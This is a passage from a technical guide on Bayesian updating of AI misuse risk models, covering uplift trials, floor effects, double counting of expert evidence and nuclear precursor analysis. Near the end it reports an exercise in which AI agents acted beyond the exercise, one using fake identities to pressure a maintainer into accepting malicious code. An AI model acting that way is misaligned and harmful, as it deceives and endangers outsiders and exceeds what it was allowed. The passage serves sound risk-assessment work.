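A study's *power* is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true effect has a given size. The trial's planners assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that 75 people per group would give 90% power. Subject-matter experts and superforecasters, surveyed separately, expected 12% and 27%.

The actual completion rates were so low that the trial lost much of its statistical power. With a base rate of 5%, a control group of 76 should produce about four completions, and an AI group of 77 about eight if AI doubles the rate. If the control group has four completions, the exact test the researchers used requires 12 in the AI group for a significant result. Averaged over all possible counts, the power is about 20% for a doubling, 57% for a tripling and 85% for a quadrupling. The trial's own calculation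 gives higher figures, 36% for a doubling of the odds and 73% for a tripling, partly because it uses the observed control rate of 6.6%. Researchers would need roughly 750 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5%.

These forecasts overestimated AI's effect, whereas the benchmark forecasts described earlier were too low. An analyst who had scaled up every AI estimate to correct for the benchmark errors would have made these forecasts less accurate. This is only one trial, but its report cites wider evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects that social science experiments find.

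### Updating an uplift ratio

Ratios are easiest to update on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a panel that has not seen the trial gives the uplift ratio a lognormal prior with a median of 2 and a log standard deviation of 0.7. The prior's 95% interval runs from 0.51 to 7.9.

The logarithm of the observed ratio, 0.79, is −0.24. If *x* of *n* people complete the task with AI and *y* of *m* without it, the standard error of that logarithm is approximately

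√(1/x − 1/n + 1/y − 1/m)

For 4 of 77 and 5 of 76, this is 0.65. The terms 1/4 and 1/5 account for nearly all of it, so the precision depends almost entirely on the nine of 153 people who finished.

The analyst then weights the prior and the study by the inverse of their variances, which are 1/0.7² = 2.04 and 1/0.65² = 2.36. The posterior mean of the log ratio is

(2.04 × 0.69 − 2.36 × 0.24) / (2.04 + 2.36) = 0.19

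Converted back to a ratio, the median is 1.2, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 3.1. A normal approximation is rough with nine completions, but the binomial likelihood gives almost the same answer here.

The trial's report also contains a more precise estimate, from a hierarchical model that the researchers fitted to the results of all five tasks after seeing how few people had finished. The model predicts that AI would multiply the success rate on a new task of the same kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The last row of the table shows the result of using this estimate as a likelihood centred at 1.39, the midpoint of the interval on the log scale.

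| Evidence used | Median ratio | 95% credible interval | Probability of any uplift | Probability of more than a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 2.0 | 0.51 to 7.9 | 84% | 50% |
| Prior and main outcome | 1.2 | 0.48 to 3.1 | 66% | 15% |
| Prior and per-task estimate | 1.5 | 0.84 to 2.6 | 91% | 15% |

The main outcome lowers the probability that AI helps at all, while the per-task estimate raises it. Either one lowers the probability of more than a doubling to about 15%, and for a risk model that agreement probably matters more than the disagreement about whether AI helps at all.

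### Why the two estimates can't be combined

The two estimates are not independent, because they come from the same people and three of the five tasks in the hierarchical model make up the main outcome. Applying both in turn would therefore give an interval that is too narrow (0.8 to 2.3, with a median of 1.3). The choice between them should depend on the node, with the main outcome used for completing a whole sequence and the per-task estimate for a single step.

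The researchers also used weakly informative priors and partial pooling, so the per-task estimate already includes a prior and its interval is a posterior interval. For the core sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the raw ratio is 0.79. Results from the other tasks and the model's assumptions moved the estimate from below 1 to above it.

Multiplying that posterior by the panel's prior therefore uses two priors. If the study's prior for the log ratio had been normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, removing it would raise the final median only from 1.48 to 1.54. The error would be larger in a smaller study. The cleanest solution is to refit the model to the original data with the panel's prior in place of the study's. The researchers have published their analysis code, which makes this easier.

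The analyst also can't multiply the ratios for separate tasks to get a ratio for the sequence. Participants had to succeed at one of the core tasks before they could attempt another, so the ratio for the later task partly reflects the earlier one. Comparing only the people who reached the later task doesn't solve this, because if AI helps weaker participants get that far, the AI group at that stage will be weaker on average and the comparison will understate the uplift.

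### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

A study has a *floor effect* when almost nobody can do the task, with or without AI. In a cyber trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND, 157 people attempted three chains of attack steps between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all participants failed the harder chains whether or not they had AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the uplift estimates were generally not significant.

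If nobody finishes in two groups of 75, the data provide almost no information about the ratio between their completion rates, but they do limit the absolute rate. With a Jeffreys prior, there is a 95% probability that the completion rate with AI is below about 2.5%. The analyst should therefore update the probability of success with AI directly and leave the estimate of the ratio unchanged.

A *ceiling effect* occurs when most of the control group succeed. In the biology trial, about 78% of people without AI passed the preliminary task, so the ratio of success rates with and without AI could not have exceeded 1.3. The observed ratio was 1.05. On the easiest core task, 55.3% succeeded without AI and 68.8% with it, a ratio of 1.25, but the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.8. The same increase in odds from a base rate of 5% would give a ratio of 1.7. An analyst who applies uplift from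 an easy task to a hard one should therefore use the odds ratio, although nobody has shown that it stays constant either.

Researchers can get around a floor effect by recording partial progress. In the biology trial, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed 21 of the 22 steps. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because, as with the 32 steps of the simulated network attack, they are not independent. An analysis that allowed for this modelled how far each person got in each task separately, and gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped. In the cyber trial, AI also helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Modellers can use results like these to update the nodes for early steps, but the results don't show that more people would finish.

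### Planning and doing

Studies of written plans and answers have found much larger effects than the laboratory trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study had 57 participants and covered eight sets of questions and on-screen problems. The ten participants who did most of the written tasks alternated between working with and without AI. The AI models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus.

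These results belong in a node for planning. Putting the 4.16 into the node for completing the laboratory work would give a posterior median of 3.8, about three times the 1.2 from the main outcome. Transformer also quotes the institute as finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Without a success rate for a control group, such a finding can update the probability of success with AI but not the uplift ratio.

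The first well-known uplift studies, from 2024, also scored written work. OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students on a ten-point scale, and mean accuracy with GPT-4 was higher by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. RAND compared plans for biological attacks written with and without a language model. Neither study found a significant difference, and the models they tested are now far out of date.

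Other laboratory evidence is thin. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten people. In a trial with two groups of five, even five successes with AI and two without it would not be a statistically significant difference.

### From participants to attackers

The biology trial's participants were mostly undergraduates, and all were paid by the hour. They had a stocked laboratory but couldn't ask anyone for help or study at home. A real attacker would have to obtain materials and equipment, and might have colleagues, more time and a stronger motive. The baseline node can account for much of this difference, since it describes attackers without AI. The ratio applies to attackers only if AI would help them by the same factor as it helped the participants.

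If the analyst doubts that, they can include the doubt in the likelihood, as with the transfer gap for test scores. Suppose the difference between the log ratios for attackers and participants has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Adding the variance of this difference to the study's variance raises the posterior median from 1.2 to 1.4 and the upper end of the interval from 3.1 to 3.8.

Safeguards also differ between studies. The biology trial used models without safety classifiers. In the cyber trial, the AI refused some requests from half of the participants who had access to it. The cyber trial's estimates therefore include some of the effect of safeguards, and a risk model with a separate node for getting past safeguards would count that effect twice.

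The length of a study also affects how much uplift it finds. Suppose a task takes people 100 weeks on average alone and 50 weeks with AI, and that anyone still working has the same chance of finishing each week. After eight weeks, 7.7% have finished without AI and 14.8% with it, a ratio of 1.9. After 200 weeks the figures are 86% and 98%, and the ratio is 1.1. An eight-week trial would therefore overstate the uplift for an attacker willing to work for years, though it would understate the uplift if people need months to learn to use AI well. The evidence on learning is mixed. Participants in the biology trial had four hours of training, and those with AI rated it less helpful in the last week than in week two. On the one task where the researchers compared them, heavier AI users did no better than lighter ones.

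### Results that go out of date

Aguirre and colleagues published their cyber results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI agents could solve every one of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with only simple instructions and a little supervision. Those agents were available in April, so the finding that AI barely helped novices was already out of date when it was published. However, like the simulated networks described earlier, the challenges had no active defenders.

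The biology trial has had no comparable retest, but its result may be going out of date as well. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the AI models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. A trial with current models could find more uplift if bad advice caused many of the failures, but better advice would change less if the main obstacle was practical skill.

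An analyst can allow for newer models by multiplying the old ratio by an uncertain factor. Suppose the analyst thinks the ratio has since risen by a factor with a median of 1.5 and a log standard deviation of 0.6. Multiplying the posterior from the main outcome by this factor gives a median of 1.8 and a 95% interval from 0.4 to 8.2. The panel's prior had a median of 2.0 and an interval from 0.5 to 7.9, so the trial would add almost nothing to what the panel believed about current models.

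### Early stopping and unpublished results

A p-value depends on when the researchers planned to stop. If they test at the 5% level after each fifth of the data and stop as soon as a result is significant, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. A Bayesian update needs no correction for this if the decision to stop depended only on data the analyst also has, or on something unrelated to the result. Four completions in 77 and five in 76 give the same likelihood whether the researchers fixed eight weeks in advance or ran out of money. When Zhang and colleagues ended one set of questions early because some participants had found the questions online, the problem was the contaminated answers, not the early stop.

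Missing studies do more damage, because published ratios will be too high if only significant results are published. For example, if AI truly doubles completion in a trial with the base rate and size discussed above, and the control group has four completions, the AI group needs 12 to reach significance. Any published ratio would then be about 3 or more, although the true ratio is 2.

Suppose a published trial found a ratio of 3, with a standard error of 0.6 on the log scale. With the panel's prior, the posterior median is 2.5. If the panel then learns of an equally large unpublished trial that found no difference, the median falls to 1.8.

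For dangerous capabilities, the bias could also go the other way. An AI developer may prefer to publish reassuring results, and researchers may withhold alarming ones because they could help attackers. The biology trial's advisory board considered the risks of publication before authorising it, and two funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on the board. This precaution is sensible, but because of it, a trial showing large uplift might have stayed private. Nobody knows which bias is stronger. Registering a trial publicly before it starts, as the biology researchers did, at least lets outsiders see when a result is missing.

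### Which results would change a decision

Before paying for a study, an analyst can work out how each possible result would change the estimate. Suppose a developer will keep an expensive safeguard only if the mean uplift ratio is above 2. The mean under the panel's prior is 2.56, so the developer initially plans to keep the safeguard. The next table assumes that five of the 76 people without AI complete the task.

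| Completions with AI, out of 77 | One-sided P-value | Posterior median | Posterior mean | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.2 | 1.36 | Drop |
| 8 | 0.29 | 1.7 | 1.90 | Drop |
| 9 | 0.21 | 1.9 | 2.03 | Keep |
| 13 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 2.56 | Keep |

By its own standard, the developer should keep the safeguard if there are nine or more completions, but the result becomes significant only at 13. Dropping the safeguard after any non-significant result would therefore be a mistake with nine to 12 completions. A result of 13 completions would be significant but would leave the mean unchanged.

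With a base rate of 5%, a trial of this size has a roughly 40% chance of leading the developer to drop the safeguard, so it could well be worth its cost. But if the developer would drop the safeguard only when the mean fell below 1.2, that would require about two completions or fewer in the AI group, less than half the control group's number. Such a result is unlikely under the panel's prior, and the money would be better spent on a larger trial or an easier task.

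## Evidence the experts had already seen

The uplift calculation assumed that the panel had not seen the biology trial. In a small field, many of the best-qualified experts will have read about it, and their estimates will already reflect the result. If the analyst then applies the trial's likelihood to those estimates, he or she counts the nine completions twice. In that example, double counting would, without any new evidence, lower the median ratio from 1.2 to about 1.0 and the probability of more than a doubling from 15% to about 5%.

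### How double counting changes an estimate

Call the distribution that experts would have given without knowing about a dataset their original belief. If they take the data into account correctly, they state

stated prior ∝ original belief × likelihood

An analyst who updates this with the same data gets

original belief × likelihood × likelihood

Multiplying by the likelihood a second time would be right only if a second, independent dataset had given exactly the same results. *On econometric inference and multiple use of the same data* (2015) explains that after the first update the data are known and fixed. An expert who knows that three incidents occurred assigns that count a probability of 1 whatever the true rate is, so updating on it again leaves the estimate unchanged.

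Suppose the original belief about a yearly rate is gamma(1, 5), with a mean of 0.2, and the experts have seen a 20-year record.

| Record and treatment | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No events, counted once | gamma(1, 25) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.002 to 0.12 |
| No events, counted twice | gamma(1, 45) | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.001 to 0.067 |
| 3 events, counted once | gamma(4, 25) | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.055 to 0.31 |
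| 3 events, counted twice | gamma(7, 45) | 0.156 | 0.059 | 0.073 to 0.26 |

Double counting pulls the mean towards the raw rate. For a harm that has never happened, the raw rate is zero, so the error lowers the estimate, here by almost half. With three events, the raw rate of 0.15 is already close to the correct estimate, so the mean hardly moves, and an analyst who checked only the mean would miss the error. The distribution is still too narrow, and the probability that the rate exceeds 0.3 a year falls from 5.9% to 1.9%.

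*Error and Inference* (2011) states the general rule that a Bayesian analysis should use the data once, to construct the posterior for everything unknown. This rule still allows some later uses of the data. *Comment* (2007), a discussion of how to check hierarchical models, argues that people use the phrase "double use of the data" too freely, and that it is fine to compute a posterior and then take an interval from it. Comparing a recorded forecast with a study's result before updating is also fine, provided the analyst doesn't then adjust the forecast to fit. Empirical Bayes does count each plant's data twice, but this has little effect when the group is large.

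### Where it happens in AI risk models

Murray and colleagues ask questions conditional on benchmark performance, so the experts don't need to know how any real model scored. An analyst who shows them actual results as background and later enters the same results as trials risks counting the evidence twice. In the phishing example, suppose the panel had already seen the nine successes in 20 simulated attempts and stated beta(12, 18). Adding the attempts again gives beta(21, 29). The mean rises only from 0.40 to 0.42, but the 20 attempts are now weighted as if there were 40.

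Well-known incidents are harder to keep out of the experts' estimates. Anyone qualified to estimate the rate of AI-assisted biological attacks knows how few biological attacks of any kind there have been in recent years, so an analyst who updates the panel's estimate on those years counts them twice and makes it too low. If a newly documented attack campaign is the reason for revising the model, the experts will already know about it when they give their estimates, and they may give it more weight than one event deserves. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), a review of methods for running expert panels, warns that people rely too much on evidence that comes to mind easily, which tends to be recent or to come from their own work.

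Data can also enter through the model's design. Murray and colleagues describe an analysis of AI-enabled cyberattacks that used more than 12,000 real incidents to choose representative scenarios, and then used expert judgment to identify the bottlenecks. If the experts know which incidents led to the choice, the analyst can't treat those incidents as new evidence about the same scenarios.

A related mistake is to count the same result at two levels of a model. PTC's *Bayesian Analysis Precautions*, from a manual for reliability software, warns against reusing an assembly's test data for its parts. Mythos Preview's ten attempts on the simulated network could update the node for taking over a network, or separate nodes for the steps involved. A model that contains both can't treat the attempts as two independent sets of results.

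Using a language model in place of a panel makes the problem harder to trace. Five experts simulated by one model share all of its training data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. The analyst also has no reliable way to learn which incident reports or benchmark results were in that data.

### Experts who rely on the same evidence

The correlated errors discussed earlier often arise because experts share evidence. This sharing is unusually well documented for a panel on reactor containment buildings, which considered accidents in which molten fuel bursts out of the reactor vessel at high pressure and heats the air inside the building. According to the NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk*, six experts estimated how much the pressure would rise at three plants, with at least three experts for each plant. At Sequoyah, one of the three plants,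 beds of ice inside the building limit the pressure by condensing steam.

No experiment had tested the ice under such conditions, so the experts relied largely on judgment for this part of the estimate. For the rest, they drew on shared evidence, including small-scale experiments and calculations with a computer program called CONTAIN. One set of calculations assumed that all the ejected fuel would help heat the air, although the experiments suggested that some of it might not. One of the six experts worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which had published the calculations.

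If the calculations were wrong, several experts could have been wrong in the same direction. The NRC did not measure how strongly the experts' judgments depended on this material. The judgments did differ, and the experts' disagreement about Surry, another of the plants, was about as large as the differences between accident cases.

New research also became available between drafts of the study and, according to the NRC, played an important role in the experts' distributions. Partly because of this research, this type of accident went from a very minor contributor to risk at Sequoyah in the first draft to a significant one in the final version. An analyst who later updated the panel's distributions with that research would have counted it twice.

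The NRC combined the experts' distributions by taking their arithmetic average, which is fairly safe when the experts' evidence overlaps. In an invented example, three experts have read the same report of 3 incidents in 20 years. Each also has five years of separate experience, with 1, 0 and 2 incidents respectively. If they had no other information, they would state gamma(4, 25), gamma(3, 25) and gamma(5, 25).

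| Method of combining the three experts | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Add all their evidence: 12 incidents in 75 years | 0.160 | 0.046 |
| Count the report once: 6 incidents in 35 years | 0.171 | 0.070 |
| Average the three distributions | 0.160 | 0.086 |

Adding everything counts the report three times and makes the result much too certain. Averaging avoids this, but it doesn't count the full 15 years of the experts' separate experience. To do better, the analyst has to know what information the experts share. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses the general problem of a decision maker who receives opinions that are dependent because of shared information.

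### Keeping the prior and the data apart

The cleanest solution is to set an evidence cut-off date and record the experts' prior before they can see the new data. The analyst then secures it, for instance by leaving a dated copy with a third party, so that nobody can change it later. This works well for planned evaluations and uplift studies, but it takes time, and someone has to keep the results from the experts. The people best able to make the estimate may be the ones running the test, and leaving them out could harm the estimate more than double counting would.

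A written list of the evidence each expert used makes other corrections possible. SHELF, the protocol that *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* follows in its case study, requires a similar record. The organisers assemble a dossier, the experts add any other evidence they know of, and everyone refers to it during the discussion. The dossier is meant to counter selective memory, but it also records most of the evidence behind the prior. The organisers should therefore leave out any results that the analyst plans to use as data.

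This preparation is slow. The case study was a one-day workshop in 2014 on long-term illness among older people. Its five experts spent the morning on training, a practice round and the dossier, and reached the quantity of interest at 14:15. SHELF also removes names from its record of the discussion, so an analyst who needs a separate evidence list for each expert has to keep those lists privately. Even a careful list will omit things that shaped an expert's view but that the expert has forgotten.

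With a cut-off date and a list, the analyst can leave the old data in the prior and update only with what comes later. An incident counts as later if the experts could not have learned of it before the cut-off, even if it had already happened. Suppose a panel meets at the end of June, and incidents come to light as in the earlier example (40% eventually, with delays of zero to six months). By the end of December, the panel's new evidence consists of the second half of the reports about January to June and the first half of those about July to December. Each half adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 years of effective exposure, so the analyst should add all the new reports to the count and 0.2 years to the exposure. Discarding the late reports about January to June because those incidents happened before the meeting would lose half the new evidence.

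Another option is to ask the experts directly for the posterior, which is what they believe after considering all the evidence, including the new data. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) treats repeated elicitation as an alternative to Bayesian updating, and points out that a poorly chosen statistical model can filter out observations that should affect the answer. For example, experts who read a full incident report may notice that the attackers nearly failed, while a Poisson likelihood uses only the count. But the experts must then weigh the evidence themselves instead of using Bayes' theorem, and they may do it badly. Without a separate prior, nobody can tell how much the data changed their minds.

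#### Removing the overlap afterwards

If the experts have already seen the data, the analyst can ask how much data their judgment is equivalent to and subtract the data they had seen. An expert might say that the estimate is equivalent to about 4 incidents in 25 years, including the published record of 3 in 20. Subtracting the record leaves 1 incident in 5 years, or a gamma(1, 5) prior, which the analyst can then update with the record as usual.

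The subtraction does not always give a valid distribution. If the expert had stated gamma(2, 15) after seeing the same record, the remainder would be minus one incident in minus five years. That would mean either that the expert gave the record less than full weight or that the stated range was too wide. With a lognormal prior, removing 20 years of exposure means multiplying the density by e^(20λ), which grows faster than the lognormal's upper tail shrinks, so the result has an infinite integral and cannot be a distribution. Capping the rate would produce a distribution, but the analyst's choice of cap would largely determine it. The method is therefore practical mainly for gamma and beta priors.

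When nobody knows how much of the data the prior already reflects, the analyst can discount the likelihood by raising it to a power, as for correlated test results. Here the power is the share of the evidence that the experts have not yet used. Suppose the experts state a gamma(1, 15) prior and are generally aware that there were no events in 20 years.

| Share of the record not yet used | Posterior | Mean |
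|---|---|---|
| None | gamma(1, 15) | 0.067 |
| Half | gamma(1, 25) | 0.040 |
| All | gamma(1, 35) | 0.029 |

If the experts started from gamma(1, 5) and gave the record half its proper weight, the middle row is correct. Not updating because of possible double counting would then leave the estimate 67% too high, a larger error than the full update would cause. The analyst has to guess the share used for the discount, so it's better to report all three rows than to present the middle one as a correction.

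### Whether experts can ignore what they know

If the experts saw the data before giving their estimates, asking what they would have said a year ago may not recover their earlier views, because people have trouble imagining not knowing something they know. A closely related tendency is hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out tend to think they would have expected it.

An experiment in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* gives the objection some indirect support. About 180 participants in training courses estimated the probability that more than 8 million Muslims lived in England and Wales in 2011, and the probability that more than 2 million did. On average, those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both questions. The pattern held in nearly all of the ten courses, though the participants were not a proper random sample. If a number in a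 question can shift people's estimates, a real result that they have been told to disregard probably can too. But these participants were not told to ignore the number, so the experiment doesn't show how well experts could disregard a result if they tried.

If experts only partly disregard data they have already seen, updating on the full record counts some of that data twice. For example, experts who know about 20 event-free years but disregard only half of them will state gamma(1, 15) when their original belief was gamma(1, 5). The analyst, thinking the prior excludes all 20 years, applies the full record and gets 0.029 instead of 0.040. If the experts had instead used everything they knew correctly, their own estimate would have been 0.040, with no update needed.

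The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on experts imagining they hadn't seen the data, but it doesn't affect priors recorded before the data existed. For past events, old forecasts and earlier versions of the risk model may contain usable priors. A language model trained before an incident could also supply an estimate unaffected by it, if the analyst blocks the model's access to newer information. Such a model may estimate the risk poorly, so its estimate would need the same checks for bias as a human panel's.

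## Learning from near misses and updating the whole model

A *near miss* is an event in which part of a harmful sequence occurs before something stops it. For the worst AI harms, most of the new evidence will come from near misses and tests of single steps. An analyst who counts only completed harms ignores this evidence and may lower an estimate that should have gone up.

### One year with four near misses

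Suppose attackers have to complete two steps to cause some harm. The yearly rate of attempts has a gamma(1, 1) prior with mean 1, the probability of passing step one has a beta(1, 3) prior with mean 0.25, and the probability of passing step two has a beta(1, 9) prior with mean 0.10. The expected number of harmful events is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 a year.

In the next year, attackers make four attempts. All four pass step one and fail at step two. The posteriors are gamma(5, 2) for attempts, with mean 2.5; beta(5, 3) for step one, with mean 0.625; and beta(1, 13) for step two, with mean 0.071. The product of the means is 0.11, more than four times the earlier estimate.

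Another analyst ignores the steps and puts a gamma(1, 40) prior, which also has a mean of 0.025, directly on the yearly rate of harms. No harm occurred, so the posterior is gamma(1, 41) and the estimate falls to 0.024, as it would after any harm-free year, whatever the attackers had done.

| One year's record | Expected harm, updating each node | Expected harm, updating the count of harms |
|---|---|---|
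| No attempts | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| Four attempts, all stopped at step one | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Four attempts, all stopped at step two | 0.11 | 0.024 |

The two analysts disagree because only one of them uses the information about how far the attackers got. The shape of the second analyst's prior has little effect. The three node priors together imply a wider distribution for the harm rate than gamma(1, 40), but updating that distribution on a harm-free year alone gives 0.022. Ignoring the information about the attackers' progress would be justified if the four attempts had no bearing on future harm, for example because they came from hobbyists who could never have passed step two.

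Updating each node assumes that next year's attempts will resemble this year's and that the four attempts were independent. If one group made all four with the same method, they are closer to a single attempt, which would raise the expected harm only to 0.036. Missing attempts that fail at step one matters less. If these always go unnoticed, the four known passes could have come from more than four attempts, but the expected harm would be 0.12, almost the same as before. Unreported near misses at step two matter more and need the correction for reporting probability.

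The node-level estimate also leaves out any route to the harm that isn't in the model. A count of actual harms would include those routes, so it is a useful check on the model. But the analyst can't apply both updates, because the four failures at step two already account for the year without harm.

### Precursors at nuclear plants

In 1978 a committee reviewing the Reactor Safety Study recommended that analysts apply the study's methods to potentially serious events as they occurred. The next year, the accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor core. The NRC then set up a programme to carry out this recommendation, as its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains.

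The programme starts from the event reports that plants send to the NRC. A first screening removes about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts enter the observed failures into the plant's risk model and calculate how likely core damage was, given those failures. An event is normally a *precursor* if this probability is at least one in a million, and a *significant precursor* if it is at least one in a thousand. In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main feedwater, its operators shut off the emergency supply by mistake, and a relief valve failed to close properly. The NRC puts the probability of core damage in that event at about one in a hundred.

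A plant can also have a precursor when nothing has started an accident. If a safety system was broken for three months, analysts calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over those months. AI developers could do the same for safeguards. In the two-step example, suppose a filter fails unnoticed for a month, and this raises the probability of passing step two from 0.1 to 0.5. The extra expected harm is 1/12 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.008 events, a third of the normal total for a year. This figure is the same even if nobody attacked that month.

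A backup generator that fails its monthly test may have been broken since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance for five of those days, the plant may have had no working backup during that time. Analysts search the plant's other reports for overlaps like this, but they miss some because they go back at most a year and because plants usually don't have to report the failure of one part of a redundant system. The risk model already allows for routine maintenance, so analysts also have to avoid counting it twice.

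### From precursors to accident rates

Adding up the precursors' probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives an accident rate more than three times the node-level estimate in the two-step example. Each of the four near misses was one step from harm, and that step had a prior probability of 0.10, so the method gives 4 × 0.10 = 0.4 harms a year. The estimate is higher because the method treats one bad year as the long-run rate of near misses and keeps step two's probability at 0.10 even though all four attackers failed there.

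More years of data would reduce the effect of luck, but they would not correct a bias in the scoring. Suppose the analyst scores every attempt at its most dangerous point. The quarter of attempts that pass step one score 0.10, and the others keep the 0.025 they had at the start. The average score is then 0.044 per attempt, although the true probability of harm is 0.025. Scoring attempts only when they reach step two removes this bias.

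The scores also depend on the risk model, so their total can't be an independent check of it. Most of the NRC's plant models don't include fires or floods that start inside the plant, and analysts assess those risks largely by judgment.

A few events can also make up most of the total risk. Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total. Adding or removing one such event would change the total by roughly a third. The NRC adds the risks into a yearly index and tests it for trends, which is safer than using them to estimate how often reactors will melt down.

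Counting accidents directly has a different problem, which is that the systems may have changed since the accidents happened. In *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk he gave as an NRC commissioner, Apostolakis (2014) considers the one core-damage accident in 3,839 US reactor-years. That gives a rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, more than five times the average of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ from the plants' own risk models. He argues that the higher figure doesn't describe current reactors, which aren't exchangeable with past ones because regulators and operators made major changes after Three Mile Island and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. He compares this with the four assassinations of US presidents in 211 years, which give a yearly risk of 0.019 that he says shouldn't be assigned to a modern president.

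Apostolakis concludes that the qualitative lessons of accidents are useful to regulators but accident frequencies are not. The argument about exchangeability is sound, but it doesn't show that the lower estimate is right. The plants' models can include only the accident sequences that analysts have thought of. And if every accident stops counting once engineers have fixed its cause, the record will always look clean. A reform usually changes only some of a model's nodes, so an analyst who updates node by node can discard the old data for those nodes and keep the rest.

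### AI agents on the live internet

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven AI models. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten runs acted outside the exercise, targeting real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

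The probability of unsanctioned behaviour should be estimated from the 10 runs in 122 that included it, not from the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI lists. Each run is a trial that either includes such behaviour or doesn't, and AISI knows how many runs there were, but actions have no corresponding number of trials. An agent that creates a fake identity, uses it to write to a maintainer and then edits its messages is carrying out one plan, and splitting that plan into more actions would raise the count without changing the risk. With the Jeffreys prior, 10 in 122 gives a mean of 8.5% and a 90% interval of about 5% to 13%, whereas dividing 19 by 122 would give almost 16%.

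Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and other material that agents in later runs found and used. An analyst who knows when each run started could estimate the basic rate from runs that began before this material appeared, and use the later runs for a separate node about agents that find other agents' work. The seven models were not exchangeable either. Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, and one came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs.

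In a risk model, the maintainer's refusal counts as one failure at a late step. If the chance that a reviewer approves such code has a beta(1, 9) prior, the refusal lowers the mean only from 0.10 to 0.09. The evidence about the earlier step is much stronger. An analyst who expected unsanctioned action in about 1 run in 100, with a beta(1, 99) prior, would now expect it in about 1 in 20 under the same conditions. Those conditions differ from ordinary use, and AISI can't yet say whether the agents understood that their actions were real, so the estimate still needs to be adjusted for the transfer gap before it can describe deployed systems.

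AISI has since begun restricting internet access and adding live monitoring in its exercises. The July results no longer show how likely an agent's action is to reach an outsider, though they are still relevant to how likely a similar agent is to attempt such an action.

### Carrying an update through the model

After updating the nodes, the analyst reruns the Monte Carlo simulation with the posteriors to recalculate the total. In the two-step example, the mean is 0.11 harms a year, but the 90% interval runs from about 0.005 to nearly 0.4.

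This calculation draws each node separately, which assumes that learning about step one would not change the estimate for step two. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

Suppose an AI model's capability is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, attackers pass step one with probability 0.45 and step two with probability 0.18. If it is low, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.02. The averages are still 0.25 and 0.10, but the probability of passing both steps is now (0.45 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.02)/2 = 0.041 instead of 0.025. The simulation can include this dependence between the steps by drawing the capability first and then using the matching step probabilities.

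The dependence also changes how a near miss affects the estimates. If one attempt passes step one and fails at step two, the probability of high capability rises from 50% to 88%, which raises the estimate for step two from 0.10 to 0.16 even though the attacker failed there. If the nodes were independent, the same failure would have lowered that estimate to 0.09. Using only two levels of capability exaggerates the effect, but an analyst who assumes independence can still update in the wrong direction.

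A Bayesian network builds in such links. In their January 2026 paper on risk thresholds, Jackson and colleagues explain that evidence entered at one node changes probabilities throughout the network, so an observed outcome also changes the probabilities of its likely causes. Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation are less distinct than Jackson and colleagues suggest. They present networks as an alternative to simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data, but Murray and colleagues run their simulation on experts' distributions, and analysts can also draw samples from a Bayesian network. The important difference is whether the model links both steps to the capability behind them.

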